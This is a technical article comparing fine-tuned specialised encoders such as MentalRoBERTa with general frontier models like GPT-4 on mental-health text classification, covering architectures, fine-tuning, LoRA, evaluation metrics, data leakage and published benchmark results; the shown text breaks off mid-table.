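# Specialised small models and general frontier models on mental-health tasks: accuracy, cost and interpretability

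## The models, the tasks and the measures

Since about 2019, researchers have used language models, programs that learn statistical patterns from large amounts of text, to look for signs of mental illness in what people write and say. The material includes forum posts, clinical notes, interview transcripts and messages to crisis services, and the models usually sort each text into a category such as "depressed" or "not depressed". Researchers use two kinds of model for this work. A specialised model is trained specifically on mental-health text or labels. It is usually small, with about 100 million to a few billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A general frontier model is one of the strongest general-purpose models of its time. Users normally access it through a company's paid interface and give it written instructions.

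Small specialised models often outperform much larger general ones. MentalRoBERTa, a specialised model from 2021, has a little over 100 million parameters. OpenAI has not disclosed the size of GPT-4, but Xu, Yao and colleagues (2023) estimate in *Mental-LLM* that it is 250 times the size of a 7-billion-parameter model, which would make it more than ten thousand times larger than MentalRoBERTa. In their tests, GPT-4 performed worse than two mid-sized models that they had trained on mental-health posts, and those two at best matched MentalRoBERTa.

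Studies comparing small and large models reach very different conclusions. Jia, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Scale*, call small models "comparable to GPT-4" because five small models came within two points of three larger ones on average, although GPT-4 beat all five on every task when no model saw examples. *Comparing traditional natural language processing and large language models* emphasises adaptation to the field, after a conventional classifier beat GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, both when prompted and when fine-tuned. *PsyEval* (2023) reaches nearly the opposite view, that smaller models lack the necessary knowledge, but it tested models on answering questions, not sorting posts. Much of the disagreement comes from which models were trained on the task, what the task was and how the researchers scored the results.

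### How an encoder produces a label

An encoder turns a text into numbers and does not write anything. Most of the specialised models in this field follow the design that Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) described in *BERT*. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and puts a special marker in front of them. The tokens pass through a series of layers, 12 in the base version, and each layer updates every token's representation using the tokens on both sides of it. The final output is a list of 768 numbers for each token and for the marker.

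Classification uses only the marker's list. A final layer holds one row of 768 weights for each possible label. Multiplying the marker's list by a row, number by number, and adding up the products gives a score for that label. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one, and the label with the highest probability is the answer. With nine labels, this layer has about 7,000 weights, compared with 110 million parameters in the rest of the model. A yes-or-no question needs only one score. *Toward explainable AI (XAI) for mental health detection based on language behavior* uses MentalRoBERTa this way, with a function that converts the score into the probability of "yes".

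An encoder built like this can only give the labels it was trained on, so adding a tenth category means training it again. Its input length is also limited, to 512 tokens for both BERT and RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT (Liu, Ott and colleagues, 2019). Longer psychiatric notes must be cut or split.

### How a generative model produces a label

A generative model such as GPT-4, Llama or Gemma writes text one token at a time, choosing each token based on those before it. To get a label from it, a user writes a prompt. The template of Xu and colleagues has four parts: the post, some context (for instance, an instruction to read the post as a psychologist would), a question such as "Is the poster stressed?", and a constraint on the output such as "Only return yes or no". Jia and colleagues copied this structure and averaged their results over five wordings of each question, which is sensible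 because the wording can change the answer.

There are two ways to read off the label. The simpler is to take the words the model writes, but these may not match any category. *Ensemble of Domain-Specific Natural Language Processing and Large Language Models* instead takes the probability that GPT-4o-mini assigns to the first token of each of nine label names and rescales the nine values to sum to one, which gives a result in the same form as an encoder's output. The study adopted this procedure for all its models as a correction to the submitted manuscript, so it makes sense to check how labels were read off before trusting a comparison.

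### Fine-tuning, domain pretraining and prompting

Fine-tuning trains a model further on labelled examples of the task, which changes its parameters. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, report that it usually requires thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples. Many mental-health datasets have only hundreds. Devlin and colleagues adjusted every parameter of BERT, but it is also possible to adjust only some. *Leakage-aware calibrated decision-level fusion for mental-health text classification* (2026) froze the lower six of twelve layers in each of its encoders and trained the rest. Generative models can also be fine-tuned, often with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged.

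Domain pretraining comes before fine-tuning and continues the model's original training on unlabelled text from one field. BERT and RoBERTa train by predicting hidden words. *Don't Stop Pretraining* (Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) tested this step separately from fine-tuning and found that text from the wrong field usually left the model worse off than no extra text. For *MentalBERT*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained the published BERT and RoBERTa for about eight more days on 13.7 million sentences from Reddit mental-health forums such as r/depression and r/SuicideWatch, and released the results as MentalBERT and MentalRoBERTa. Both models still need a classification layer and training on labelled examples before they can detect depression.

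Prompting does not change a model's parameters. A zero-shot prompt gives the model only instructions, and a few-shot prompt adds some worked examples. Brown and colleagues typically gave GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, between 10 and 100 examples, while Jia and colleagues gave their small models one to four per category. The examples affect only that one answer, so each new prompt has to include them again.

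Size and specialisation are therefore separate. A fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini is a specialised model, even though it runs on OpenAI's computers. The models that Jia and colleagues tested, such as Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, are small but had no mental-health training, so their results are not evidence about specialised models. The review *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Mental Health* describes a case where GPT-4 was the best untuned model on patient interviews but did not beat a fine-tuned version of its predecessor, GPT-3.5.

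Papers also define "large language model" differently. Sakai and Lam (2026), in *Large Language Models for Health Care Text Classification*, include BERT and its relatives, and they report that large language models consistently beat traditional machine learning. Because that finding covers fine-tuned encoders, it cannot support a claim that GPT-4 beats RoBERTa. Another 2026 review, *Natural Language Processing Applied to Psychiatric Clinical Notes*, uses the term only for generative models with billions of parameters.

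### Local general models

Hospitals often cannot send patient notes to an outside company, so their practical alternative to a specialised model is a local general model, a general-purpose model with downloadable parameters that runs on the institution's own machines. Local general models are not frontier models. Several important studies compare RoBERTa with a local general model but do not test a frontier model.

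In *Detection of Self-Harm in Electronic Mental Health Records*, Kormilitzin, Joyce and colleagues (2026) compared a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on up to 1,084 expert-labelled notes with Google's Gemma3-27b, which has 27 billion parameters and was not fine-tuned. They ran Gemma inside the secure computing environment of an English mental-health trust, storing its parameters at reduced precision so that it would fit on one modest graphics processor. They used the same notes to write and check Gemma's prompt, so Gemma also depended on expert labels. On a test set of 268 notes, Gemma did better at the full task and RoBERTa did slightly better at a simplified yes-or-no version. The study shows what a hospital can do on its own secure systems, but not how RoBERTa would compare with the strongest commercial models.

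The models in *Two-Stage Extraction of Clinical Course Information From Psychiatric Discharge Summaries* also run on a hospital's machines, but they count as specialised rather than general because the researchers fine-tuned them on psychiatric records.

### The main jobs

In *The Applications of Large Language Models in Mental Health*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2025) reviewed 95 articles, of which 67 dealt with screening for or detecting disorders, 31 with supporting treatment and 11 with counselling or education. Some articles covered more than one of these tasks. The tasks differ a good deal in how well they suit each kind of model.

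Detecting a condition is the simplest task. The model reads a post, or everything a user has posted, and returns yes or no. Its answer is compared with a label that a clinician or trained annotator assigned, or one inferred from, for instance, the forum where the post appeared.

Tasks that grade severity or suicide risk use several ordered categories. A common scheme for suicide risk has five, from lowest to highest: supportive comment, indicator, ideation, behaviour and attempt. Mistaking an attempt for a supportive comment is a worse error than mistaking it for ideation, so some studies also report Kendall's tau, which measures how well a model ranks cases from mild to severe, even if its exact labels are wrong.

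Extracting facts from clinical notes means finding particular statements and putting them into a structured form. Kormilitzin and colleagues wanted to know whether a patient had self-harmed and, if so, whether this was within the previous 90 days. Notes that mentioned only thoughts of self-harm, or a risk of it, did not count. Gemma had to return its answer in a fixed data format with the supporting words from the note. *Practical Guide to Large Language Models for Information Extraction* (Saha and Edgcomb, 2026) teaches clinical teams a similar workflow and lists inconsistent output format among the obstacles to clinical use.

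Diagnostic questions test a model's knowledge. *PsyEval* uses exam-style medical questions about mental health, and other studies give the model a short case description and ask for a diagnosis. An encoder can choose among fixed options but cannot write an answer.

Only generative models can hold a conversation, but either kind of model can label one afterwards. *MHDash* (Zhang, Mohawk and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of labelling on 1,000 simulated ten-round dialogues that GPT-4o wrote from real posts. Signs of risk may emerge only gradually in these dialogues.

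### The measures

In this invented example, a crisis service has 1,000 messages, 50 of them from people at severe risk, and two models label each message "severe" or "other".

| | Model A: "severe" | Model A: "other" | Model B: "severe" | Model B: "other" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 severe messages | 40 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| 950 other messages | 60 | 890 | 10 | 940 |

All the usual measures come from these eight counts.

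| Measure | How to compute it | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | correct labels ÷ all messages | 93% | 96% |
| Recall on severe | severe messages found ÷ all severe messages | 80% | 40% |
| Miss rate on severe | severe messages missed ÷ all severe messages | 20% | 60% |
| Precision on severe | severe messages found ÷ all messages labelled "severe" | 40% | 67% |
| F1 on severe | 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) | 0.53 | 0.50 |
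| F1 on other | the same formula for "other" | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Macro-F1 | plain average of the two F1 scores | 0.75 | 0.74 |

Model B has the higher accuracy but misses three times as many people at severe risk. A program that labelled every message "other" would also be more accurate than Model A, at 95%, but would identify none of them. This happens because the 950 ordinary messages make up most of the count. Zhang and colleagues saw this in practice when simple baselines and advanced commercial models had similar overall accuracy but very different results on high-risk cases.

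Macro-F1 partly corrects the problem by giving rare and common categories equal weight, so the program that never answers "severe" scores only 0.49. But Models A and B still score nearly the same, because B's better precision offsets its worse recall. If missing someone is worse than a false alarm, a service needs the recall or miss rate for the severe category itself. Ji and colleagues reported recall alongside F1 for this reason.

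Two other averages are common. Weighted F1 weights each category's F1 score by the category's size, so it behaves much like accuracy, giving Model A 0.94 and Model B 0.96. Balanced accuracy, which Xu and colleagues use, is the average of the recall for each category, and it favours Model A, at 0.87 against 0.69. Which model ranks higher can therefore depend on which average a paper reports in its abstract.

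Precision also depends on how common the condition is. If only 5 messages in 1,000 were severe, and Model A kept the same recall and false-alarm rate, about 6% of its alerts would be correct instead of 40%. Test sets often contain a far higher share of positive cases than ordinary practice does, because researchers select for them.

Small test sets are another difficulty. One widely used dataset for grading suicide risk has 100 users in its test portion, about six of them in the "attempt" category. Finding or missing one of those six changes recall for that category by about 17 percentage points, more than many of the differences papers report between models.

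### Model versions

GPT-4, the general model in many of these comparisons, dates from 2023. Jia and colleagues' 2025 paper takes its GPT-4 scores from the earlier study by Xu and colleagues. As of December 2026, the strongest public general models are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. A result in which RoBERTa beats GPT-4 does not show that it would beat any of these.

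A newer model can also do worse than an older one on a particular task. In *Pre-Trained Language Models for Mental Health*, GPT-3.5 scored higher than GPT-4 at sorting Arabic mental-health questions into types, both with and without examples. Each result applies only to the model version, prompt and labels that the researchers used.

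## Building a specialised model

To build a specialised model, a team chooses a base model, sometimes continues its pretraining on text from the field, collects labels, fine-tunes the model on them and validates the result. The extra pretraining adapts the model to the field, while fine-tuning adapts it to a particular task. Some models have only one of the two. RoBERTa fine-tuned on posts about stress has no extra pretraining, and MentalRoBERTa, as released, has not been fine-tuned for a task.

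*coTherapist* (2026) used both pretraining and fine-tuning on a Llama model that writes text to support therapists, and showed what each changed. Pretraining on textbooks made the model's clinical terms more precise but gave it a lecturing tone. The model was then fine-tuned on therapists' side of counselling conversations to change the tone.

### Choosing a base model and adding domain pretraining

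In 2021 Ji and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and the domain-pretrained version of each on the same eight datasets. The table gives F1 scores in percent.

| Dataset and task | Test set | BERT | MentalBERT | RoBERTa | MentalRoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eRisk, depression | 619 | 88.5 | 86.2 | 92.3 | 93.4 |
| CLPsych 2015, depression | 300 | 62.8 | 62.6 | 66.1 | 69.7 |
| Depression_Reddit, depression | 406 | 90.9 | 94.6 | 95.1 | 94.2 |
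| UMD, suicide risk | 490 | 58.0 | 58.3 | 60.3 | 58.6 |
| T-SID, suicidal ideation | 960 | 88.5 | 88.6 | 88.8 | 89.0 |
| SWMH, several disorders | 10,883 | 70.5 | 71.1 | 72.0 | 72.2 |
| SAD, causes of stress | 685 | 62.7 | 67.3 | 67.5 | 68.4 |
| Dreaddit, stress | 715 | 78.3 | 80.0 | 80.6 | 81.8 |

The choice of base model mattered more than the domain pretraining. Using RoBERTa instead of BERT added 2.8 points on average, while domain pretraining added 1.1 points to BERT and 0.6 to RoBERTa. Plain RoBERTa beat MentalBERT on all eight datasets. MentalRoBERTa beat plain RoBERTa on six, but its largest gain, on CLPsych, amounts to about eight more correct answers among 300 users. On SWMH, which has by far the largest test set and uses inferred labels, the gain was 0.1 points.

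By December 2025, even that small advantage had disappeared on one stress task. In *StressRoBERTa*, Alqahtani, Kayi and Diab (2025) continued RoBERTa's pretraining on 108 million words from Reddit users who reported a diagnosis of depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress disorder. They fine-tuned the resulting model, StressRoBERTa, and six other encoders on 2,936 tweets to detect people reporting their own chronic stress, then tested them on 839 more. RoBERTa, MentalBERT and MentalRoBERTa all scored 81% F1, and StressRoBERTa scored 82%. On Dreaddit, RoBERTa, MentalRoBERTa and StressRoBERTa all scored 81%. Alqahtani and colleagues credit the one-point gain to their narrower choice of conditions, but a gap that small on 839 tweets could easily be chance, and they acknowledge the comparison needs repeated runs and significance tests.

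The loss from pretraining on the wrong field is easier to see. ClinicalBERT, trained on hospital notes, scored 75% on the same tweets, five points below ordinary BERT, and found only 64% of the true cases. In the 2021 tests, it scored 13 points below BERT on eRisk.

Repeated runs matter because training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples. A number called the seed fixes these choices, so training with several seeds shows how much the score varies by chance. In *No Transformer Beats Six Covariates*, Kua, Hasan and colleagues (2026) trained seven encoders with five seeds each to predict, from essays that members of a British birth cohort wrote at 11, which of them would report depressive symptoms at 23. They tested the encoders on 1,446 people using AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random person with symptoms above a random person without them, so random guessing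 scores 0.5.

On children's essays from 1969, all seven encoders averaged between 0.64 and 0.67. BERT ranked first on three seeds and last on another. None of the five domain-pretrained models, including MentalBERT, MentalRoBERTa and StressRoBERTa, detectably beat its general counterpart after correction for multiple tests. The essays are very unlike Reddit posts, so this is weak evidence about forum data. However, when Kua and colleagues continued the pretraining on the essays themselves, the gains were only 0.007 to 0.026, and none was significant after correction. A logistic regression on six childhood facts, such as sex and teachers' ratings of behaviour, reached 0.737 without using the essays.

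In a better-matched test, Almalki, Alharigy and colleagues (2026, *MentalMARBERT*) continued the pretraining of three Arabic encoders on about 250,000 tweets about mental health, then fine-tuned them to sort tweets into five disorders or none. Macro-F1 rose from 0.854 to 0.862 for MARBERT and did not change for the other two. The researchers attribute MARBERT's gain to its original training on a billion tweets, which already matched the new material. AraBERT became the best of the three at predicting hidden words in the new tweets, but its classification did not improve, so a good fit to the unlabelled text is a poor guide to whether the extra pretraining has worked.

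A stronger general model can also make up for the lack of domain pretraining. In *Enhancing Mental Health Classification with Layer-Attentive Residuals and Contrastive Feature Learning*, Elgabry, Hamdi and Shaban (2026) reached 74.4% F1 on SWMH with RoBERTa-large, against 72.2% for MentalRoBERTa. RoBERTa-large has twice as many layers as MentalRoBERTa, but the researchers also changed the training objective and used every layer's output, so the gain may not come from size alone. It makes sense for a new project to start with the strongest base model its hardware can run, and to try domain pretraining only if plenty of unlabelled text closely resembles the text the model will classify.

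### Collecting labels

A specialised model learns its task from labelled examples, so it also learns any faults in the labels. Almalki and colleagues used keywords to find candidate tweets and had four experts in psychology and mental health label 50,670 of them. Any two experts agreed on about 80% of the tweets. Some of a model's errors on such data will therefore be on tweets the experts disagreed about.

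Inferred labels are much cheaper, but they can make it unclear what a model is being trained to detect. *Leakage-aware calibrated decision-level fusion for mental-health text classification* builds its 262,276 records by merging five public collections and mapping their labels onto four categories. Posts labelled "bipolar" went into depression and posts labelled "stress" into anxiety. A model trained on these records learns that mapping, however accurate the model is.

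The choice of comparison posts also matters. *A Benchmark Suite of Reddit-Derived Datasets for Mental Health Detection* (2026) takes its control posts from forums on unrelated subjects such as travel and geopolitics, and excludes users who posted in both kinds of forum, which prevents some contamination. But a model can do well on such data by distinguishing posts about illness from posts about other subjects, which doesn't help in a clinic where all patients write about their health.

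### What fine-tuning adds

Kermani, Perez-Rosas and Metsis (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of LLM Strategies for Mental Health Text Analysis*, measured the effect of fine-tuning by using one model, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, in four ways on two datasets. The first has 20,000 tweets labelled with six emotions, 16,000 of them for training and 2,000 for testing. The second, SWMH, has 34,824 Reddit posts for training and 10,882 for testing.

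The researchers fine-tuned the model for one pass through the training data. For zero-shot prompting, they gave it the list of categories and asked it to choose one. For few-shot prompting, they added two random examples per category. The fourth method, retrieval, added the three training examples most similar to each new text to the prompt.

| Dataset and measure | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Retrieval | Fine-tuning |
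|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions, accuracy | 49% | 39% | 47% | 91% |
| Emotions, macro-F1 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.87 |
| SWMH, accuracy | 68% | 45% | 56% | 80% |
| SWMH, macro-F1 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.81 |

Fine-tuning had the highest accuracy, by 42 points on emotions and 12 on mental-health conditions. It also raised recall on the suicide category from 0.56 to 0.75, though the fine-tuned model still did worst on that category. Prompts with examples did worse than prompts without them. Retrieval was 64% accurate when the search found highly relevant examples and 31% accurate when it found poor ones.

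Kermani and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning helped more on emotions partly because it works better with a larger training set. But by their own figures, the emotion dataset is the smaller of the two. A simpler possibility is that zero-shot prompting already did fairly well on SWMH, which left less room for improvement.

The prompting results may also understate what the model could do. On SWMH, each label the few-shot model gave was correct at least 64% of the time, but only 45% of posts got the correct label, so at least 30% of posts must have received none of the four labels. The prompts were simple and the same throughout, so better wording or a stricter method of extracting the answers might have narrowed the gap. The study included no encoder or frontier model. Its 0.81 is not comparable with MentalRoBERTa's 72.2% on SWMH, because Kermani and colleagues report four categories in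 the dataset, while Elgabry and colleagues describe a fifth, a control class.

### LoRA

Adjusting all 8 billion parameters of such a model takes a great deal of memory. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, avoids most of this. A language model stores its parameters in large tables of numbers called matrices. LoRA leaves each original matrix W as it is and learns a correction to add to it:

W′ = W + (α / r) × B × A

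If W has 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns, A has r rows and 1,024 columns, and B has 1,024 rows and r columns. The product BA is the same size as W. The rank r is small, and α is a fixed number that sets the strength of the correction. Training changes only A and B.

At rank 8, A and B each contain 8 × 1,024 = 8,192 values, or 16,384 in total. W contains 1,048,576, so LoRA trains 1.6% as many values. At rank 64, which Kermani and colleagues used, the share for a matrix of this size would be 12.5%. They also stored the frozen parameters at a reduced precision of four bits each to save more memory.

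LoRA's low-rank correction can change the model in only a limited number of ways. Almalki and colleagues compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on the same encoder, using five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data serves once as the test set. Full fine-tuning scored 0.004 higher in macro-F1 in one design and 0.011 higher in another. An encoder with about 100 million parameters is small enough to fine-tune in full on a single graphics processor, so LoRA is mainly useful for generative models with billions of parameters.

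### A small generative model trained for the field

Kim, Hwa and Rahman (2024), in *mhGPT*, asked whether training on mental-health text could make a small generative model competitive with larger ones. They trained a model with 1.98 billion parameters on a 5% sample of a collection of 49,812 research articles and about 6.5 million Reddit posts and comments, mostly from forums on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, depression and anxiety. They then fine-tuned it with LoRA for each task and did the same with Gemma-2B, a general Google model with 2.51 billion parameters. The scores are F1 in percent.

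| Task | mhGPT | Gemma-2B | MentaLLaMA-chat-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRF, feelings of not belonging | 72.0 | 81.2 | 76.5 |
| Dreaddit, stress | 73.6 | 68.7 | 75.8 |
| SAD, causes of stress | 57.7 | 45.2 | 63.6 |
| MultiWD, dimensions of wellness | 70.3 | 72.7 | 75.1 |

Gemma-2B, which had no specialised mental-health training, outperformed mhGPT on two of the four tasks, including by nine points on IRF. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the 6 trillion tokens of general text used to train Gemma. Their claim to have beaten larger models rests on a comparison with MentaLLaMA, a family of Llama models trained on mental-health instructions. mhGPT beat the basic 7-billion-parameter version on all four tasks but lost to the 13-billion-parameter chat version on all four.

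The paper also says mhGPT performs similarly to MentalBERT and MentalRoBERTa, which it calls notably larger. But MentalBERT has 110 million parameters, about one-eighteenth as many as mhGPT. MentalRoBERTa had scored 81.8% on Dreaddit and 68.4% on SAD in 2021, well above mhGPT. These results give no reason to train a generative model on mental-health text for sorting short posts into fixed categories. Training mhGPT cost about $3,200 in rented computing, plus time on the hospital's own machines.

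### Texts longer than 512 tokens

Each layer of a standard encoder compares every token with every other token, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. A text of 512 tokens requires about 262,000 comparisons per layer, and one of 4,096 tokens requires 64 times as many. This is why BERT has a 512-token limit. Many mental-health texts are longer, especially when the input is everything a user has posted. The median input is over 2,500 tokens in the CLPsych dataset and over 1,500 in the UMD dataset.

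The simplest way to handle a text that is too long for the model is to cut it, but the model then misses anything after the cut, such as an overdose mentioned in the last paragraph of a note. Another way is to split the text into pieces, classify each one and pool the results. If the model gives one of ten pieces a 90% probability of severe risk and the others 5%, the average is only 13.5%, which hides the high-risk piece. Using the highest probability avoids this but produces more false alarms on longer texts. If the model wrongly flags 2% of harmless pieces, and these errors are independent, it will flag about 18% of harmless ten-piece texts. With either pooling rule, the model cannot connect a statement in one piece with a correction in the next. Overlapping the pieces helps only when the statement and correction are close together. Training is also harder, because the label applies to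 the whole text and most pieces may contain no evidence for it.

Long-input models can process long texts without splitting them. Longformer compares each token only with its neighbours and with a few tokens that are compared with the whole text, so computation grows in proportion to text length. In *Domain-specific Continued Pretraining of Language Models for Capturing Long Context*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) continued Longformer's pretraining on the Reddit text they had used for MentalBERT. The resulting model, MentalLongformer, accepts up to 4,096 tokens. Its F1 on CLPsych rose from 54.9% with 512 tokens of input to 76.3% with 4,096, compared with 69.7% for MentalRoBERTa. On UMD it rose from 59.7% to 72.5%, compared with 58.6% for MentalRoBERTa.

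The improvement came from the longer input, not the field training. Plain Longformer reached 75.5% and 72.9% on the same two datasets, and the plain and field-trained versions each had the higher F1 on four of eight datasets. Longer input did not always help. Plain Longformer's score on CLPsych fell from 74.6% to 62.5% when the input grew from 2,560 to 3,072 tokens, then recovered. Some of this variation is probably noise, since the test set had 300 users, but Ji and colleagues also suggest that irrelevant material in the extra text can hurt the model. They recommend a standard encoder for posts under 512 tokens.

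### How training fails and how each failure shows

A model trained on too few examples of a rare category learns to avoid that category, so its recall there is low. The RoBERTa model of Kormilitzin and colleagues had this problem with rare labels for when self-harm took place. Copying examples does not help, because the copies add no new people and no new ways of describing the illness. *Leakage-aware calibrated decision-level fusion*, for example, used a merged file with about 70 altered copies of each of the 500 original schizophrenia posts, made by swapping synonyms and deleting words.

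Almalki and colleagues split the decision between two models. The first separates tweets about any disorder from the rest, and the second identifies the disorder. Macro-F1 was 0.862, against 0.856 for a single model. The gain is small, and any case the first model misses never reaches the second.

**The same author or text in training and test data.** The sign of this problem is a very high score that falls when the data is split properly. The altered copies caused it too. When the researchers divided the merged file at random, 50% of the test records were copies of a training post or originals whose copies were in the training data. Standard software for finding near-duplicates flagged only 29% of the test records, and 30% of the records it didn't flag were still linked to training data. The researchers fixed this by dividing the original posts first and keeping each copy with its original.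 The same paper reports that Hammad and Rababah's macro-F1 dropped from about 0.96 to 0.67 after a similar correction.

Having one author's posts in both the training and test data causes a milder version of the problem, because a model can recognise a person's style. The effect depends on how much each person wrote. Utsa (2026), in *Early Linguistic Pattern of Anxiety from Social Media Using Interpretable Linguistic Features*, got 89.3% F1 when splitting by author and about 90% when splitting by post, but the people posting typically contributed only one or two posts each. The control posts also lacked consistent user names, so the split could be strict only for the anxiety half. *Predicting Mental Health Help-Seeking Behaviour on Reddit* (2026) has a stricter design. It keeps each user on one side of the split and adds a second test, in which the models train on users who first appeared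 before 2022 and are tested only on users who appeared later.

When posts are labelled by the forum they come from, a model can score well by learning the forum's vocabulary, since a word like "schizophrenia" almost reveals the label. To test for this, researchers replace condition names with a blank and measure how far the score falls. In *Leakage-aware calibrated decision-level fusion*, macro-F1 fell from 0.844 to 0.753. The drop was much smaller in *MATCHA* (2026), a dataset of Chinese posts, where masking condition names and other clinical terms lowered the score from 0.953 to 0.936 in one part of the data and from 0.842 to 0.833 in another.

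A small fall in score after disorder terms are masked does not prove that the model has learned anything about the illness. Utsa found disorder terms in 72% of anxiety posts and 0.7% of control posts, and masking them lowered the score by less than one point. But that classifier used only 13 measurements, such as sentiment, text length and the rate of words like "I" and "my", so it did not use the disorder terms directly. Length and style can also be shortcuts when the control posts come from a different kind of forum.

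Testing on text from another source can expose shortcuts that masking misses. In *Cross-Platform Generalisation Failure in Mental Health Natural Language Processing*, Pall and Yadav (2026) trained four encoders on 35,556 posts. Macro-F1 was 0.86 to 0.88 on 7,620 test posts from the same collection, about 0.30 to 0.33 on 6,257 Reddit comments and 0.28 to 0.32 on 2,883 tweets. Part of this drop comes from the labels, because the new test sets were labelled for emotions, which Pall and Yadav converted into conditions, counting anger as stress and fear as anxiety. They also cut every text to 64 tokens, which shortened 59% of the original test posts but almost none of the comments or tweets. When they fine-tuned the models further on 10% of each new test set (625 comments or 286 tweets), average AUC on the remainder rose by 0.216. The gain could come from adapting to the new platform's language,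 the new meaning of the labels or both, but it shows that a few hundred labelled examples from the place of use can improve performance substantially.

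## Comparing the models on social-media posts

Most claims that a small model has beaten a much larger one are based on tests with posts from Reddit and X (formerly Twitter). These posts are the easiest to test a model on because they are public and mostly short, and researchers have labelled many of them. Fine-tuned models win nearly all of these comparisons. The margin ranges from nothing measurable to about 30 points, and much of that variation comes from how the researchers ran the comparison and where the labels came from.

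### Where the GPT-4 baseline comes from

The GPT-4 scores that later researchers have reused come from Xu and colleagues, who defined six tasks on four Reddit collections. They used posts labelled by human annotators and avoided inferred labels. For one collection, four practising psychiatrists had graded the suicide risk of 500 users. Xu and colleagues tested the June 2023 version of GPT-4 with several prompts and compared it with BERT and MentalRoBERTa, each fine-tuned for a single task. They also fine-tuned two mid-sized generative models, Alpaca and FLAN-T5, on all six tasks together. The table gives balanced accuracy, and the GPT-4 column shows the best result from any prompt, with or without examples.

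| Task | Test set | GPT-4 | BERT | MentalRoBERTa | Fine-tuned FLAN-T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stress, yes or no | 715 posts | 0.725 | 0.783 | 0.831 | 0.802 |
| Depression, yes or no | 711 posts | 0.724 | 0.763 | 0.790 | 0.759 |
| Depression, four levels | 711 posts | 0.656 | 0.690 | 0.736 | 0.756 |
| Suicidal thoughts, yes or no | 379 posts | 0.647 | 0.678 | 0.723 | 0.677 |
| Suicide risk, yes or no | 100 users | 0.760 | 0.500 | 0.853 | 0.868 |
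| Suicide risk, five levels | 100 users | 0.441 | 0.332 | 0.373 | 0.481 |

MentalRoBERTa beat GPT-4 on five of the six tasks, by 7 to 11 points. With about 700 test posts, chance can move a score by roughly 3 points either way, so MentalRoBERTa's leads on stress and depression are unlikely to be due to chance. Even plain BERT, with no mental-health pretraining, beat GPT-4 on the first four tasks, though only by 3 to 6 points.

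The two results on 100 users are much weaker evidence. GPT-4 beat MentalRoBERTa only on the five-level task, by 6.8 points. The "attempt" category has only six users, so getting one more of them right adds 3.3 points to the five-category average, and two could account for nearly all of the lead. BERT scored 0.500 on the yes-or-no version, the same as a model that always gives one answer, which suggests that its training on 400 users failed.

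Better prompting raised GPT-4's average score only slightly. Telling it to answer as a psychologist added 0.2 points on average, although the gain on the four-level depression task was 6.7. Adding one example per category, which Xu and colleagues could do only for the three tasks with short posts, raised the average by 0.9 points. Fine-tuning needed little data. Alpaca fine-tuned on a tenth of the training posts, fewer than 300 per collection, scored on average only 5.9 points below the version trained on all of them.

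### What a fair comparison needs

Both models should label the same test items, because one set of posts can easily be harder than another. Researchers should also write and choose their prompts on separate data, because trying several prompts and reporting the best test score uses the test labels to pick the prompt. Xu and colleagues' "best prompt" figures have this fault, which favours GPT-4, yet GPT-4 still scored lower. More often, researchers make the opposite mistake and treat the result of a single unchecked prompt as the model's ability. In a later study by Kallstenius's group, an error in prompt format accounted for about 14 points.

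It is harder to give the models equal access to labels. A fine-tuned model may have been trained on thousands of labelled posts, while the prompted general model was given a handful or none. That comparison is reasonable if the question is what a team can achieve with the labels it already has, but it does not show that the general model is worse at understanding the posts. To test that, researchers would have to fine-tune the general model on the labels too, or at least put the annotators' instructions in its prompt.

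The general model should also be current. The newest frontier model in any of the comparisons below is GPT-4o, from 2024. Newer models are harder to compare fairly, because the standard Reddit collections have been public for years and a general model may have been trained on them, perhaps with the labels attached, which would help it. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 may have been trained on the posts, but argue that this matters little if the labels were not included.

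Comparing two models on the same posts requires a paired test, usually McNemar's, which uses only the posts where one model was right and the other wrong. In a small example, *AI as the Interpreter for Identifying Root Causes and Emotional Themes* (R, Ahmed and O’Connor, 2026) compared two models trained on the same collection of 800 labelled Reddit posts. One was a fine-tuned version of PaLM 2, a large Google model from 2023. The other was a classifier that Google's AutoML service built automatically. The models had to pick the main cause of the writer's distress from four options: drugs and alcohol, early life, personality, or trauma and stress.

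On 50 posts that neither model had seen, PaLM 2 agreed with the human consensus on 40 and AutoML on 34. Both were right on 28 posts and both were wrong on 4, so only the other 18 help show which model is better. PaLM 2 alone was right on 12 of these, and AutoML alone on 6. If the models were equally good, each would have a 50% chance of being the one that was right on each of these posts. A split at least as uneven as 12 to 6 would then occur about 24% of the time, so PaLM 2's 12-percentage-point lead could plausibly be due to chance.

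### Small general models against GPT-4

Jia and colleagues compared the average scores of five general models of about 2 to 4 billion parameters with those of a group of larger models: GPT-4, Alpaca (7 billion) and FLAN-T5 (11 billion). Their headline macro-F1 scores for yes-or-no tasks, 0.64 for the small group and 0.66 for the large one, are the averages for the stress task only. Over all four yes-or-no tasks, the averages are 0.635 and 0.648.

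The larger models' scores vary widely, which the averages don't show. These are the zero-shot scores of the larger models and the two best small ones.

| Model | Mean of four yes-or-no tasks | Depression, four levels | Suicide risk, five levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.755 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.688 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.650 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
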